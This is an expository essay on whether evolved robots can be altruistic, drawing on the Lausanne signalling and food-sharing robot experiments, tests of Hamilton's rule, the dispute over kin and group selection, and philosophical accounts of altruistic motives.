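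Finally, under individual-level selection, a warning has a tiny cost to the signaller because it helps rivals for the 200 places. If a warning that loses the signaller no points saves nine other robots 5 points each, it raises the average score of the 1,000 robots by 0.045 points.

An experimenter could measure the cost of signalling directly by disabling one robot's light in an evolved colony and leaving the other robots unchanged. If that robot scored more points over many trials than it did with a working light, the difference would be the cost. Without such a test, altruism among the individually selected clones remains only a possibility.

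### Weak altruism

The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson proposed a broader definition in the 1970s. He calls a behaviour weakly altruistic if it lowers the actor's fitness relative to the other members of its group, even if it increases the actor's own number of offspring. Strong altruism, the standard kind, reduces the actor's absolute number of offspring.

Under individual-level selection, the size of a robot's disadvantage depends on which robots it is compared with. The robot that gives a warning without losing any points itself falls 5 points behind each of its nine companions in the colony, but only 0.045 points behind the population average. If the warning also earned it 2 points, perhaps because the others stayed out of its way, West and colleagues would call the warning mutual benefit, while on Wilson's definition it would still be weak altruism.

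The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the dispute with a game in which a weak altruist does something that gives itself 10 additional offspring and its partner 20.

| | Partner is a weak altruist | Partner is not |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak altruist** | 30 | 10 |
| **Non-altruist** | 20 | 0 |

When the two types meet, the weak altruist gains 10 additional offspring and its partner gains 20, so the weak altruist always does worse than its partner. But if pairs form at random and a proportion p of the population are weak altruists, a weak altruist has 30p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 20p additional offspring on average, and a non-altruist has 20p. Weak altruists therefore average 10 more offspring than non-altruists, however common they are. This means weak altruism spreads without any relatedness, which strong altruism cannot do.

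West and colleagues conclude that calling such behaviour altruism is misleading, since an individual interested only in its own offspring would do the same. Wilson replies that the non-altruist does better within every mixed pair, so weak altruism can spread only because pairs with altruists produce more offspring than pairs without them. He considers this selection between groups, even though each group has only two members.

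Wilson and his critics mean different things by individual selection. Wilson compares two individuals in the same group. His critics compare what one individual would achieve by helping and by not helping, with the same partner in both cases. Neither comparison is mistaken, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the newer theory of group selection is mathematically equivalent to kin selection in most if not all cases. The two sides would therefore usually expect the same behaviour to evolve. In a reply to Wilson, West and colleagues defend kin selection mainly because it produces models that biologists can apply more easily to particular species.

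The disagreement is sharper when groups compete. West and colleagues describe a group of N individuals, each with one unit of resources. A cooperator puts its unit into a common pot, which returns m units for the whole group to share equally. The richer of two groups has a relative success of 1, and the poorer has P. An individual's fitness is its share of its group's resources multiplied by its group's success.

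In groups of ten with m set to 3, a single cooperator gives up its unit and gets back 0.3, while its nine companions end up with 1.3 each. The cooperator has 2.5 per cent of its group's 12 units, whereas each member of a group without cooperators has 10 per cent of that group's units. If P is below 0.25, the cooperator still has higher fitness than a member of the group without cooperators, so it gains by cooperating even though it ends up with less than its companions.

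Under colony-level selection, a robot's share of the points didn't affect its offspring at all, because the ten members of a colony all entered the pool or all stayed out. A robot that warned therefore had no fewer expected offspring than its companions, so its warning wasn't even weakly altruistic. The warning would count as altruistic only if the points themselves were treated as fitness. A robot that lost points for the benefit of its colony would then seem to sacrifice itself for its group, which may be why the word "altruism" seems so natural here.

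The absolute count is more useful for determining what a robot gave up. It separates helpers that do better by helping from helpers whose behaviour can persist only if the benefits go to others with the same controller, whereas Wilson's definition calls both altruistic.

### Whether a colony of clones is a society

Suppose that each of the ten clones in a colony warns the others once. Each robot loses 20 points by giving its own warning and gains 45 from the other nine, so it ends up 25 points better off than in a colony where nobody warned. It may seem odd to call this altruism when every robot benefits.

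Altruism concerns the effect of the robot's own behaviour. If one robot had stayed dark while the others warned, it would have been 45 points ahead instead of 25. Warning therefore reduced its score by 20 points, regardless of what it received from the others. West and colleagues distinguish the effect of an individual's own behaviour from the total, which also includes the effects of companions' behaviour. They call this total neighbour-modulated fitness.

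The researchers mutated each new genome before making ten copies of it, so any mutation that switched off the light did so in all ten robots, and no clone could have stayed dark while its companions warned. In most theories of altruism, the greatest danger is a freeloader that arises among the helpers, benefits from their help and outbreeds them, but a colony of clones could never contain one.

Each colony started from one genome, as a body starts from one fertilised egg, which supports the objection that the colony resembles a body more than a society. Skin cells die to protect the rest of the body, but we don't call them altruistic. On this view, the ten robots are parts of a single individual, which cannot be altruistic towards itself.

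Biologists can answer that the process Hamilton described also produced bodies. Nowak (2006) lists multicellular organisms, along with genomes, social insects and human society, as based on cooperation, in which replicators give up some of their reproductive potential to help others. On this view, a skin cell that leaves no descendants outside the body is an extreme case of helping relatives and should not be excluded for being extreme. Biologists also routinely study clonal groups as societies. The reference article *Altruism* gives the example of soldier aphids, which come out to attack intruders when something disturbs the colony. These colonies begin with a single female that reproduces by cloning. Floreano and colleagues cite bacteria that exchange chemical signals in clonal colonies as an example of communication among kin.

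The objection that clones are like parts of one body is most convincing under colony-level selection, where the colony competed and reproduced as a unit and no robot had prospects of its own. Warnings were mutually beneficial in that treatment anyway, so accepting the comparison changes little. Under individual-level selection, each robot had its own score and its own chance of entering the pool, so one clone could succeed where another failed. We can therefore still ask what a warning cost the robot that gave it, which is all the biological definition requires. In ordinary speech, altruism implies more, including a possible conflict between the altruist's interests and those of others, and ten copies of one controller hardly have such a conflict.

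### Warnings that bring the sender nothing

In the Lausanne experiments, the researchers decided who was related to whom, but relatedness can also arise from where individuals live. Ackley and Littman (1994), in *Altruism in the evolution of communication*, simulated a population in which speaking truthfully brought the speaker no tangible benefit. Individuals could talk only over short distances and bred over about the same distances, so they mostly talked to family. Communication evolved, and so did what Ackley and Littman call information parasites, which exploited it.

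According to Tal's (1998) seminar notes on the paper, the population lived on a grid of 128 by 128 groups of eight individuals. All members of a group faced the same arrangement of stimuli, so what one sensed was useful to the rest. Each individual had a small neural network and earned a score based on how it dealt with food and predators. Without communication, the best possible score was −12.

The outcome depended on how individuals moved between groups. When migrants moved at random, a type appeared that could score 26 in a group of its own clones, but another type, which scored −12, misled these individuals and nearly wiped them out. When migration depended on score, communicators appeared after about 5,000 simulated days and eventually reached scores of up to 142. A single disruptive newcomer then usually could no longer destroy a successful group. Tal notes that Ackley and Littman ran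 each version only once or twice, so the exact numbers could be partly due to chance.

Tal also reports that communication needs a partial overlap between the individuals who talk to each other and those who breed with each other. If the two hardly overlap, those who benefit are not relatives. It is less obvious why complete overlap should be a problem, but the derivation of Hamilton's rule suggests a reason. There, the additional offspring displaced random members of the population. Suppose that they displace members of the actor's own group instead, and that each group member carries the gene with probability q. The change in the number of copies is then

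−c + bq − q(b − c) = −c(1 − q).

The benefit b cancels out because other relatives lose whatever a recipient gains. Selection therefore opposes help that lowers the helper's fitness, and neither favours nor opposes help that doesn't affect it. Helpfulness can spread only if helpful groups can send offspring elsewhere.

Reggia, Schulz and colleagues (2001), in *Conditions Enabling the Evolution of Inter-Agent Signaling in an Artificial World*, asked which environments favour warnings and which favour calls about food. Their agents moved about a grid of 60 by 60 cells, ate what they found and fled from predators they saw. They could see three cells ahead and hear signals from six cells away. Signalling was risky because predators also heard the signals and moved towards them, and food calls attracted competitors. One gene controlled the use of predator signals and another the use of food signals.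 If a gene made no difference, mutation alone would leave it switched on in about half the agents.

When 200 agents faced 20 predators and only surviving agents could become parents, 95 per cent of the agents came to use predator signals. Predators killed these signalling agents about a fifth less often than silent ones, but the signalling agents starved more often because they spent a third of their time fleeing. When the researchers instead drew ten candidates at a time and let the two with the largest food reserves reproduce, only 4 per cent of the agents used predator signals. The warnings still reduced deaths from predators, but hungry survivors rarely became parents.

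Calls about food spread to nearly all the agents when there were few sites and each had plenty of food, since callers then lost little by sharing. With eight small sites, 32 per cent of agents used food signals when parents and newborn agents had random locations, compared with 89 per cent when neighbours mated and their young stayed close by. Reggia and colleagues point out that living close together puts signallers within earshot of each other and also makes neighbours more genetically similar, and that their simulations do not separate the two effects. *How does altruism evolve?*, a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, reports a later paper by Kay, Keller and Lehmann, which concludes that the way a population is spread out favours altruism only if it makes neighbours related.

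The predator warnings spread even when parents and young were placed at random, so relatedness between neighbours can't explain why. The reason may be that, in Reggia and colleagues' setup, the gene that made an agent send warnings also made it heed them. Agents without the gene ignored every warning, so all the benefits went to carriers. Biologists call a gene with a similar effect a greenbeard, after Richard Dawkins's example of a gene that gives its bearers green beards and makes them help others with green beards. The recipient of such a gene's help is always a carrier, so r in Hamilton's rule is effectively 1.

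This set-up also rules out the silent listener, which heeds warnings but never gives any. Reggia and colleagues acknowledge this, but say their assumption is reasonable when calling benefits the caller or its close relatives. They expect silent listeners to do better than callers when unrelated animals compete for food. Their results therefore show when agents benefit from belonging to a group that exchanges warnings, but not that sending warnings would survive if agents could listen without sending. The 2007 robots had separate weights for lighting up and for responding to light, so a silent listener could evolve among unrelated robots.

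### Alarm calls that help the caller

A warning may also help the animal that gives it. In 1975 Eric Charnov and John Krebs argued that this could explain alarm calls in birds without altruism. A bird that has seen a hawk knows where it is, but the birds that hear the call know only that there is danger. When the flock takes off, the caller can use this advantage to keep other birds between itself and the hawk. Calling is mutual benefit if it still leaves the listeners safer than they would be without it, and selfish manipulation if it puts them in more danger.

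Field studies have found that calling can help or harm the caller. According to Reggia and colleagues, it lowers the caller's own risk in meerkats but raises it in ground squirrels and dwarf mongooses. Among ground squirrels, the callers' relatives are often within earshot, as we would expect from Hamilton's rule. Calls about food vary in the same way. Ravens that call at a carcass attract other ravens, which eat some of the meat but also help hold off the pair that owns the territory.

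An observer who heard only the calls could not tell these cases apart, and neither could one who saw only the robots' lights. If the robots that turned away from a blue light would otherwise have blocked the sender's way off the black paper, the sender gained points by warning them. In that case, even the individually selected clones were signalling for mutual benefit.

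## Robots that shared food and the test of Hamilton's rule

Nobody measured how much a robot lost by producing a warning light, so we can't be sure that any of the warnings were altruistic. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) avoided this problem in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. They let each robot share the points for its food with its companions, and fixed how many points it lost and how many the others gained. They also varied the relatedness within groups, so they could check whether altruism spread when Hamilton's rule predicted that it would. Biologists can seldom do this with living things, because it is very hard to work out how many offspring are lost or gained because of a single helpful act.

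### The choice between keeping and sharing

The experiment used Alice robots, wheeled machines measuring 2 by 2 by 4 centimetres. Eight of them searched an arena 50 centimetres square for eight food items. To collect an item, a robot had to push it into a strip 4 centimetres wide along the arena's only white wall. Each robot had four infrared sensors to detect nearby objects and distinguish food from other robots, and two vision sensors to locate the white wall.

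The six sensor readings and a constant input fed three intermediate units, which fed three outputs. The network had 33 adjustable weights. Two outputs set the wheel speeds, and the third determined whether the robot kept or shared an item it delivered. If the robot kept the item, it received c points. If it shared the item, it received nothing and each of the seven other robots received b/7 points, or b in total. Sharing changed only the scores, since the item ended up against the white wall either way.

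A population consisted of 200 groups, or 1,600 robots, and each group foraged ten times, for 60 seconds each time. A robot's chance of passing on its genome was proportional to its own points. Each bit of the genome mutated with a probability of 0.5 per cent, or about 1.3 changes per genome. Each population evolved for 500 generations. The evolution took place in simulation, as it had in the 2007 experiment.

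Some groups consisted of eight clones (relatedness r = 1) and others of eight robots drawn at random (r = 0). For intermediate levels, Waibel and colleagues mixed clones with unrelated robots. Seven clones and one unrelated robot gave a relatedness of about 0.75. Three genomes in the proportions 6:1:1 gave about 0.54, and 3:3:2 gave about 0.25. These figures are essentially the chance that a randomly chosen companion is a clone. In the group of seven and one, each of the seven clones has six clones among its seven companions and the eighth robot has none, so the average is 7/8 × 6/7 = 0.75.

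The researchers combined the five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, c/b. The smallest ratio was 0.01, and the other four matched the four positive levels of relatedness, so each of those levels had one treatment exactly at the threshold in Hamilton's rule. They avoided a ratio of zero because unrelated robots would then have gained nothing by collecting food, and many populations died out without collecting any. They ran 20 replicate populations for each of the 25 combinations, 500 in total.

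### Why sharing was altruistic

A robot that shared an item gave up c points and got nothing in return. Because its own points determined its chance of having offspring, sharing lowered that chance in every treatment, even among clones. The other robots could not reciprocate later, since the network had no memory of past encounters and all the robots looked alike. Sharing was therefore altruistic in the strict biological sense. It was also altruistic on Wilson's broader definition, because the sharer lost points relative to the rest of its group.

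Under this selection procedure, every point raised a robot's chance of reproducing by the same amount, so we can put points directly into Hamilton's rule. This avoids another difficulty with the individually selected robots of 2007, whose points mattered only if they lifted a robot into the best 200.

Floreano and Keller reserve the word "cooperation" for acts that raise the fitness of both the helper and the recipient, so by their definition the robots' food sharing was altruism but not cooperation. West and colleagues define cooperation more broadly, and by their definition it was both.

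An earlier experiment by the same laboratory is easy to confuse with this one. Ten robots pushed small tokens, which earned a point for the robot that pushed them, or large tokens, which took at least two robots to push and earned a point for everyone in the group. A robot that helped with a large token also scored, so it gave up only the small tokens it could have pushed in the meantime. Winfield (2024) describes this earlier experiment in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* and credits it with confirming Hamilton's rule quantitatively, but the quantitative test was the later experiment on keeping and sharing.

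### Two treatments worked through

Let b be 1 point, and consider first the treatment with r = 0.75 and c/b = 0.25. A robot that keeps an item earns 0.25 points. If it shares the item, the others receive 1 point between them, and on average 0.75 of that goes to robots with the same controller. Sharing therefore changes the controller's total by

rb − c = 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 = +0.5.

Unlike the colonies of clones in the 2007 experiment, these groups could contain a freeloader. Suppose each robot delivers one item, and the seven clones share while the eighth robot keeps its food. Each clone receives 6/7 of a point, or about 0.86, from the other six. The eighth robot receives a full point from the clones and 0.25 for its own item, for a total of 1.25, the highest score in the group. Sharing can still spread, because the sharing controller has seven copies scoring 0.86 each, while robots in a group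 where everyone keeps their food score only 0.25 each.

In the treatment with r = 0.25 and c/b = 0.75, keeping an item earns 0.75 points. If the robot shares, only a quarter of the benefit goes to its clones on average, and the result is

rb − c = 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 = −0.5.

The rule now predicts that sharing will die out, although the group would be better off if everyone shared. If eight robots each delivered one item, they would get 1 point each if they all shared, compared with 0.75 if they all kept their food.

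### How much the robots shared

In the first generation, the weights were random, so the third output was "share" for about half of the items. Foraging improved quickly, and the proportion of items shared rose or fell depending on the treatment.

| Treatment | Prediction | Items shared after 500 generations | Variation between populations (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| r above c/b | Sharing spreads | Nearly all | 0.018 |
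| r equal to c/b | No selection either way | Not significantly different from half | 0.204 |
| r below c/b | Sharing declines | Very few | 0.015 |

F is the variance between populations divided by its largest possible value. It is 0 if all populations share equally and 1 if each shares either everything or nothing. When r equals c/b, a controller does equally well by sharing and by keeping, so the level of sharing should drift at random to different values in different populations. With an average of 50 per cent, an F of 0.204 means a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points.

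These treatments at equality are also the most sensitive part of the test. The levels of relatedness were about 0.25 apart, so a small error in the predicted threshold could not be detected in the other treatments. At equality, even a small error would have given sharing a steady advantage or disadvantage, and over 500 generations most of the 20 populations would probably have evolved in the same direction.

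Sharing never disappeared or became universal, because mutation kept producing robots that did the opposite of the rest. The further r was from c/b, the closer sharing came to 0 or 100 per cent, as we would expect if stronger selection removed these mutants faster.

Each robot in a mixed group shared with its clones and with strangers alike. The differences in sharing were between populations that had evolved under different conditions, so the Los Angeles Times' *Simulation upholds a theory of natural selection* was wrong to report that the robots were about twice as likely to help identical twins as other siblings.

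### Mutations with several effects

Hamilton's rule is derived for a gene whose only effect is to make its carrier help. But of the 33 weights that served as the robots' genes, 21 led to the intermediate units, which all three outputs used, so a mutation in one of these weights could change both a robot's steering and its sharing. Biologists call this pleiotropy. Epistasis means that the effect of one gene depends on which other genes are present.

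To find out how common these effects were, Waibel and colleagues mutated 4,000 robots from the last generation of each of the two treatments above, shifting one weight per robot by 32 of its 256 steps. They then compared each robot's behaviour before and after the mutation over 100 trials.

With r = 0.75, the mutation significantly changed how much 432 of the robots shared. In 189 of these (44 per cent), it also changed how much food they collected. With r = 0.25, it significantly changed how much 140 robots shared, and in 54 of these (39 per cent) it also changed how much food they collected. The paper's lower figures, 4.91 and 1.36 per cent, are percentages of all the mutants tested. The result for r = 0.25 is weak evidence, because 140 is 3.5 per cent of the 3,961 robots tested, and a test at the 5 per cent significance level can produce that many positives by chance.

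The evidence for interactions between genes is stronger. In 59 per cent of cases in one treatment and 58 per cent in the other, the effect of a mutation depended on whether the robot already carried another one. About two in five mutations also had large effects, changing the amount of food collected by more than a quarter.

Each of these findings made the test harder for Hamilton's rule. A mutation that increased sharing could spread because it also improved steering, or disappear because it made steering worse. Its effect could change as the rest of the genome evolved. The rule's original derivation also assumes weak selection, meaning that individuals differ only slightly in fitness, and mutations with such large effects violate that assumption. Any of these complications could have shifted or blurred the threshold, but sharing still took over once r exceeded c/b.

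### Whether the altruism was built in

One might object that the researchers built the altruism into the experiment. They supplied an output for sharing, chose the payoffs, and provided clones to receive the benefits. Half of the items were shared from the start, so the experiment can't explain how a helpful act first arises. And when the number of offspring is proportional to points and the points add up, Hamilton's rule follows from algebra. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, reports a consensus that the classical rule works when fitness effects are linear and independent, which is how Waibel and colleagues set the payoffs.

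The paper's own wording makes the objection look worse than it is. Waibel and colleagues call the robots' score "inclusive fitness". As *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* explains, this term covers an individual's influence on the transmission of its genes, both through its own reproduction and through that of its relatives. If the procedure had credited robots for helping their relatives, it would have rewarded altruism directly, and the result would have been worthless as a test. But the actual score was

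c × (items the robot kept) + b/7 × (items the others shared).

This formula includes only the points that the robot received and has no term for sharing or relatedness. Sharing spread because robots that shared were often in groups with clones that also shared, and so received more. By contrast, *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (2026) uses Hamilton's rule as a condition for when a robot should accept a loss to benefit its team, with "relatedness" standing for things like shared objectives.

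The researchers also did not design the controllers, whose weights started at random. Selection had to produce robots that could find food and push it to a wall at the same time as it adjusted how much they shared. Hamilton's rule was derived for simple genes, and Waibel told the Los Angeles Times that its close fit to the results surprised him because the theory does not account for genes that affect many traits.

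The algebra guarantees the threshold under simple genetics, and the experiment showed that it also held in finite populations with strong mutations and interacting genes. This result is more modest than the discovery that robots evolve altruism, but the designers did not build it into the experiment.

The network's design may still have made the test easier than it looks. The third output had its own weights, so some mutations could change sharing without affecting the wheels. More than half of the mutations that significantly changed sharing had no significant effect on foraging. Sharing would have been harder to evolve if it had depended on the same movements that a robot needed to feed itself.

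Later simulations have relied less on the designers' choices. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016), 100 robots foraged in pairs, with either a clone or a random partner. Over 500 generations, helping rose to high levels between clones and stayed very low between unrelated robots in all ten simulations. Since a robot could help its partner by accident, the researchers also measured how often robots helped when the partner was invisible. Robots evolved with unrelated partners helped less often than this, so they were actively avoiding helping.

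*Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024) uses no scores. Its simulated agents live and reproduce continuously as long as they meet a minimum condition set by a simple model of their physiology. Agents that fed their kin still evolved. The designers had to make feeding others possible, but they no longer decided how many offspring a meal was worth.

### Nowak's objection and the dispute over the rule

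Martin Nowak, a Harvard biologist who was not involved in the 2011 study, said that it "tells us nothing" about whether Hamilton's rule makes correct predictions for actual biological systems. MIT Technology Review, which reported the remark, pointed out that he had written against the rule. Troy Day, a mathematical biologist at Queen's University in Ontario who was also not involved, told the Los Angeles Times that the simulated robots provided convincing data for a genetic basis of altruism.

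Nowak is right that we can't learn from the robots how much an alarm call harms a ground squirrel or helps its relatives; field biologists have to measure that. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, used long-term records of a wild population in which some birds help to raise the young of others. They found that the helpers are altruistic, because the work reduces their chances of survival. They also note that few studies have tested Hamilton's rule in the wild, and hardly any in vertebrates that breed cooperatively.

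The disagreement about the robots was part of a larger dispute over Hamilton's rule. In 2010 Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson attacked the theory behind the rule in *Nature*, and 137 biologists signed one of the replies, according to *Evaluating inclusive fitness* (Woodford 2019). Part of the dispute is about which version of the rule people mean. *Hamilton's rule and its discontents* distinguishes a special version, which needs restrictive assumptions, from a general version, which does not. Read most charitably, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson's claim that the rule "almost never holds" applies to the special version.

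Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, explains that in the general version, researchers record how many offspring individuals had, fit a straight-line model to the data, and use its slopes as b and c. The condition rb > c then holds exactly when the trait increased in that generation. But researchers must already know whether it increased before they can calculate the slopes, so the calculation yields no new prediction. Nowak, McAvoy and colleagues (2017), in *The general form of Hamilton's rule makes no predictions*, conclude that no experiment can test this version.

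That criticism does not apply to the robots, because Waibel and colleagues fixed r, b and c before evolution began, so the prediction could have failed. They were testing the special version, but in conditions that met one of its most disputed assumptions, that costs and benefits add together. Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013), in *Limitations of inclusive fitness*, argue that we can't assume this in general. For example, if it takes several animals to drive off a predator, one helper achieves nothing alone.

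Waibel and colleagues acknowledge that a shared item was worth the same however many other robots shared. They reply that gene interactions create a similar problem because they also make fitness depend on combinations. This is only a partial answer, because interactions between genes inside one robot don't change how much the item it shares is worth to another.

A further experiment could make a shared item worth more to robots that also share. van Veelen's general framework covers such cases by adding terms to the rule. If the effect of help depends on whether both partners cooperate, the condition becomes

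b₀,₁r₀,₁ + b₁,₁r₁,₁ > c,

where the first term is the familiar benefit multiplied by relatedness, and the second covers the additional effect of both partners cooperating. The original rule would leave out the second term and could put the threshold in the wrong place.

### Robots as models of animals

The robots may confirm Hamilton's rule without being good models of animals. To assess them as models, Winfield uses questions that Barbara Webb developed for robot models in biology, including which animal the model represents, how much detail it leaves out, whether it works by the same mechanisms, and how closely its behaviour matches the animal's. The token-pushing robots represent social animals in general and no particular species, but Winfield rates their performance match as high because they agree with Hamilton's rule. That rating is generous because it is based on a comparison with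 an equation, not with the behaviour of any animal.

Webb has argued that researchers should model particular species instead of inventing creatures. Seth's reply, *Don't throw the baby iguana out with the bathwater* (2009), agrees that targeting real animals is valuable but says there are many other routes to biological relevance. Seth's view seems more reasonable for the food-sharing experiment. Hamilton's rule is meant to apply to anything that reproduces and inherits traits, so an invented creature is a legitimate test case, although it can't be used to estimate how often real species meet the rule's conditions.

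Winfield's main criticism is that evolutionary robotics models artificial selection rather than natural selection. The researchers choose what to reward, much as a farmer chooses which cows to breed, and Winfield calls the process "robot husbandry". In the food-sharing experiment, they set a fixed rate at which food turned into offspring. For a wild animal, the same meal might decide whether it survives a hard winter but make almost no difference in summer.

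Winfield also lists the bare, unchanging arenas, the small number of generations compared with biological evolution, and the overly simple link between genes and behaviour. In the robots, each gene set the strength of one connection, whereas an animal's genes act through a long process of development. Physical robots can make up for some of this, because real motors and wheels differ slightly from one another and nobody has to program the laws of physics. The robots in the sharing experiment evolved in simulation, so they lacked this advantage.

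In return, the researchers could control relatedness, costs and benefits in a way no field biologist can. Winfield quotes John Maynard Smith's 1992 remark that we have only been able to study one evolving system, life on Earth, so anyone who wants to generalise about evolution has to look at artificial ones.

Artificial systems are especially useful for showing what altruism does not require, because one clear counterexample is enough. Waibel and colleagues point out that biological altruism evolved in their robots even though the robots had no genes devoted to altruism and no sophisticated cognitive abilities.

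## Altruism as a motive

In everyday speech, whether an act is altruistic depends on why someone did it. Christine Clavien and Michel Chapuisat illustrate this with Mother Teresa in their reference article *Altruism*. If we learned that she had served the poor of Calcutta only because she feared going to hell, we would probably not call her an altruist. A father may ruin himself to put his son through law school while the son secretly dreams of becoming a ballet dancer. The sacrifice doesn't make the son happy, but most people would still call the father's motive altruistic. We can't identify such motives by counting offspring, so philosophers and psychologists use a separate concept, psychological altruism.

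### Ultimate and instrumental desires

On the most common definition, an act is psychologically altruistic if it is motivated by an ultimate desire for someone else's well-being. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson use a version of this definition in *Unto Others* (1998). An ultimate desire is for something for its own sake, while an instrumental desire is for something only as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants an espresso and believes the best place to get one is a bar on Main Street, so they want to go there. Their desire to go to Main Street is instrumental. Chains of instrumental desires must end in ultimate ones, since otherwise they would run in a circle or never end.

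Suppose a woman drives a sick neighbour to hospital because she wants him to recover. Her motive is altruistic if she has no further reason for wanting this. If she wants it only because he owes her money, her ultimate desire is for the money, though her action looks the same in both cases.

Psychological egoists, such as Thomas Hobbes, hold that all ultimate desires are self-interested. Their opponents claim only that some are desires for another's good. Both could be wrong about human motives, because some desires are neither self-interested nor altruistic. In 1726 Joseph Butler pointed out that a vengeful person may want an enemy to suffer, which is a desire for neither the enemy's good nor the avenger's. Wanting great works of art to survive is another example. An agent that lacks altruistic desires is therefore not necessarily selfish.

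Biologists use "ultimate" differently. For them, an ultimate explanation describes why a trait evolved, and a proximate explanation describes the mechanism that produces it. Clavien and Chapuisat point out that a desire to help, even an ultimate one, belongs to the proximate explanation. Hamilton's rule can explain why controllers that share food spread through a population, but to find out whether the robots had a motive for sharing, we have to look at how the controller works.

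Biological and psychological altruism can each occur without the other. Worker ants are a standard example of biological altruism because they are mostly sterile and raise the queen's offspring, but Clavien and Chapuisat think ants have too little cognitive ability to form any idea of another's welfare. Conversely, a mother may care for her child purely for the child's sake, but biologists don't count her care as altruism because it increases her reproductive success by keeping her own offspring alive.

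Sober argues that natural selection may have favoured parents who really care about their children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on biological altruism, the reasoning is that such parents will probably look after their children better than parents who only pretend to care, and so leave more descendants. If so, evolution can produce unselfish motives because the behaviour they lead to helps the parent reproduce.

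### The argument against altruistic robots

It may seem obvious that a robot with 30 weights has no motives. Setting out the reasoning is still useful, because people who disagree about the robots reject different parts of it:

1. Altruism requires a desire for another's good.
2. A desire for another's good requires a representation of that good.
3. The controller of the 2007 robots represented no other robot's good.
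4. Therefore the robots were not altruistic.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The premise about the controller is the easiest to check, because Floreano and colleagues fully describe the ten inputs, and a robot could respond only to what reached it through them.

| Inputs | What they register | What they could reveal about another robot |
|---|---|---|
| Food contact (1) | Grey paper under the robot, now or in the last few seconds | Nothing |
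| Poison contact (1) | Black paper under the robot, now or in the last few seconds | Nothing |
| Red light (4) | Amount of red in each quarter of the view | A robot may be blocking the glow |
| Blue light (4) | Amount of blue in each quarter of the view | A robot may be there with its light on |

The two contact inputs concern only the robot itself. The red inputs change when a companion gets in the way, but their values are the same whether that companion is feeding or losing points.

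The blue inputs are the best candidates for a representation of another robot's good. In a colony that signals poison, blue light on the left often means that a companion on the left is losing points, so the receiver could be said to register the companion's misfortune. But the receiver only turns away, which does nothing for the companion. The light that is supposed to be altruistic comes from the sender, which mostly can't detect the robots its warning might help, because they are still crossing bare floor, mostly with their lights off.

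A representation of another's good would also have to serve as a goal. In one respect, a thermostat comes closer to having a goal than the 2007 robots did. It has a thermometer that registers the room's temperature and a setting for the temperature the room should have, and it turns on the heating when the two differ. The robots' poison input registers a state of affairs, as the thermometer does, but nothing in their controller corresponds to the setting. The network never compares the present situation with a target.

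The robots' history can show that the warning light had a function, but this isn't enough to show a goal, because things can have functions without having desires. If the light evolved because it kept other robots off the poison, then keeping them off was its function. A heart likewise has the function of pumping blood without wanting the blood to circulate.

The robots that shared food in the 2011 experiment are a more difficult case, because they lost points by helping and their sensors could tell other robots from food. But the benefit they gave was also points, which existed only in the researchers' records, and no sensor could detect how many a companion had or needed. Although their sharing was biological altruism, their controllers did not represent another robot's good either.

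### Desires as predictions

Daniel Dennett's theory of the intentional stance challenges the claim that a desire requires a representation. Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume it will do what it was designed or evolved to do, as when we set an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if this last strategy reliably predicts its behaviour, so we don't need to find a part that stores each desire.

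This doesn't mean that everything we can describe as having desires has them. Dennett imagines someone explaining that a lectern stays where it is because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. The prediction is correct, but we could make it without the beliefs and desires.

If we take the intentional stance towards a robot from a colony that signals poison, we might suppose that it wants its companions to stay off the poison and believes that its light will warn them. This correctly predicts that it will usually light up on the black paper, but it would fail if we moved the robot into a colony that signals food, where the others approach blue light. An agent that wanted its companions to avoid the poison would stop using its light there once it noticed that the light attracted them. The robot would go on lighting up, because its weights are fixed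 and none of its inputs registers what happens to the others. The description "it lights up when its poison input is high" predicts its behaviour in both colonies.

Dennett's theory therefore makes it easier to count as having desires, but it doesn't imply that the robots had an altruistic one. Someone who accepts the theory could more reasonably say that the robots wanted food for themselves, since they steered to the food from random starting points and stayed there, much as an agent that wanted food would. Their controllers had so few weights, though, that this description saves little effort in predicting their behaviour. A desire for food also would not explain the warning light, which did not help the sender find food.

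Philip Kitcher's *Varieties of Altruism* (2010) leads to a similar result in a different way. Kitcher compares what an agent wants when its action will affect someone else with what it would want if the action affected nobody else. An altruist's desire shifts towards what the altruist believes the other person wants. The shift must come from noticing the other's wishes, not from expecting something in return. Someone who would want a whole cake if alone, but wants to give half to a hungry friend, is an altruist in this sense.

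On this account, altruism comes in degrees. People differ in how far their desires shift, for whom and in which situations, and in how well they understand what others want. The robots don't fit even at the bottom of this scale, because a robot on the poison has nothing that could shift in response to another's wishes. If its ten inputs have the same values, it will do the same thing whether or not any companion is around to benefit.

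### Help without a motive

Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz's *The Ways of Altruism* (2018) defines a desire as any state that represents a goal to pursue and moves the organism towards it. The organism needn't put the goal into words or think it over, so someone who feels an immediate urge to help a particular person, without picturing the result, can still be a psychological altruist.

Piccinini and Schulz contrast desires with what they call automatisms, such as reflexes and fixed patterns of movement, which produce behaviour without representing a goal. Their example is a cow that gives us milk because something has triggered its milk-ejection reflex. The cow benefits us, but it would be strange to call it generous or selfish. They conclude that automatic help is neither altruistic nor egoistic in the psychological sense. Schulz (2016) had already described reflex-driven helpers this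 way in *Altruism, egoism, or neither*.

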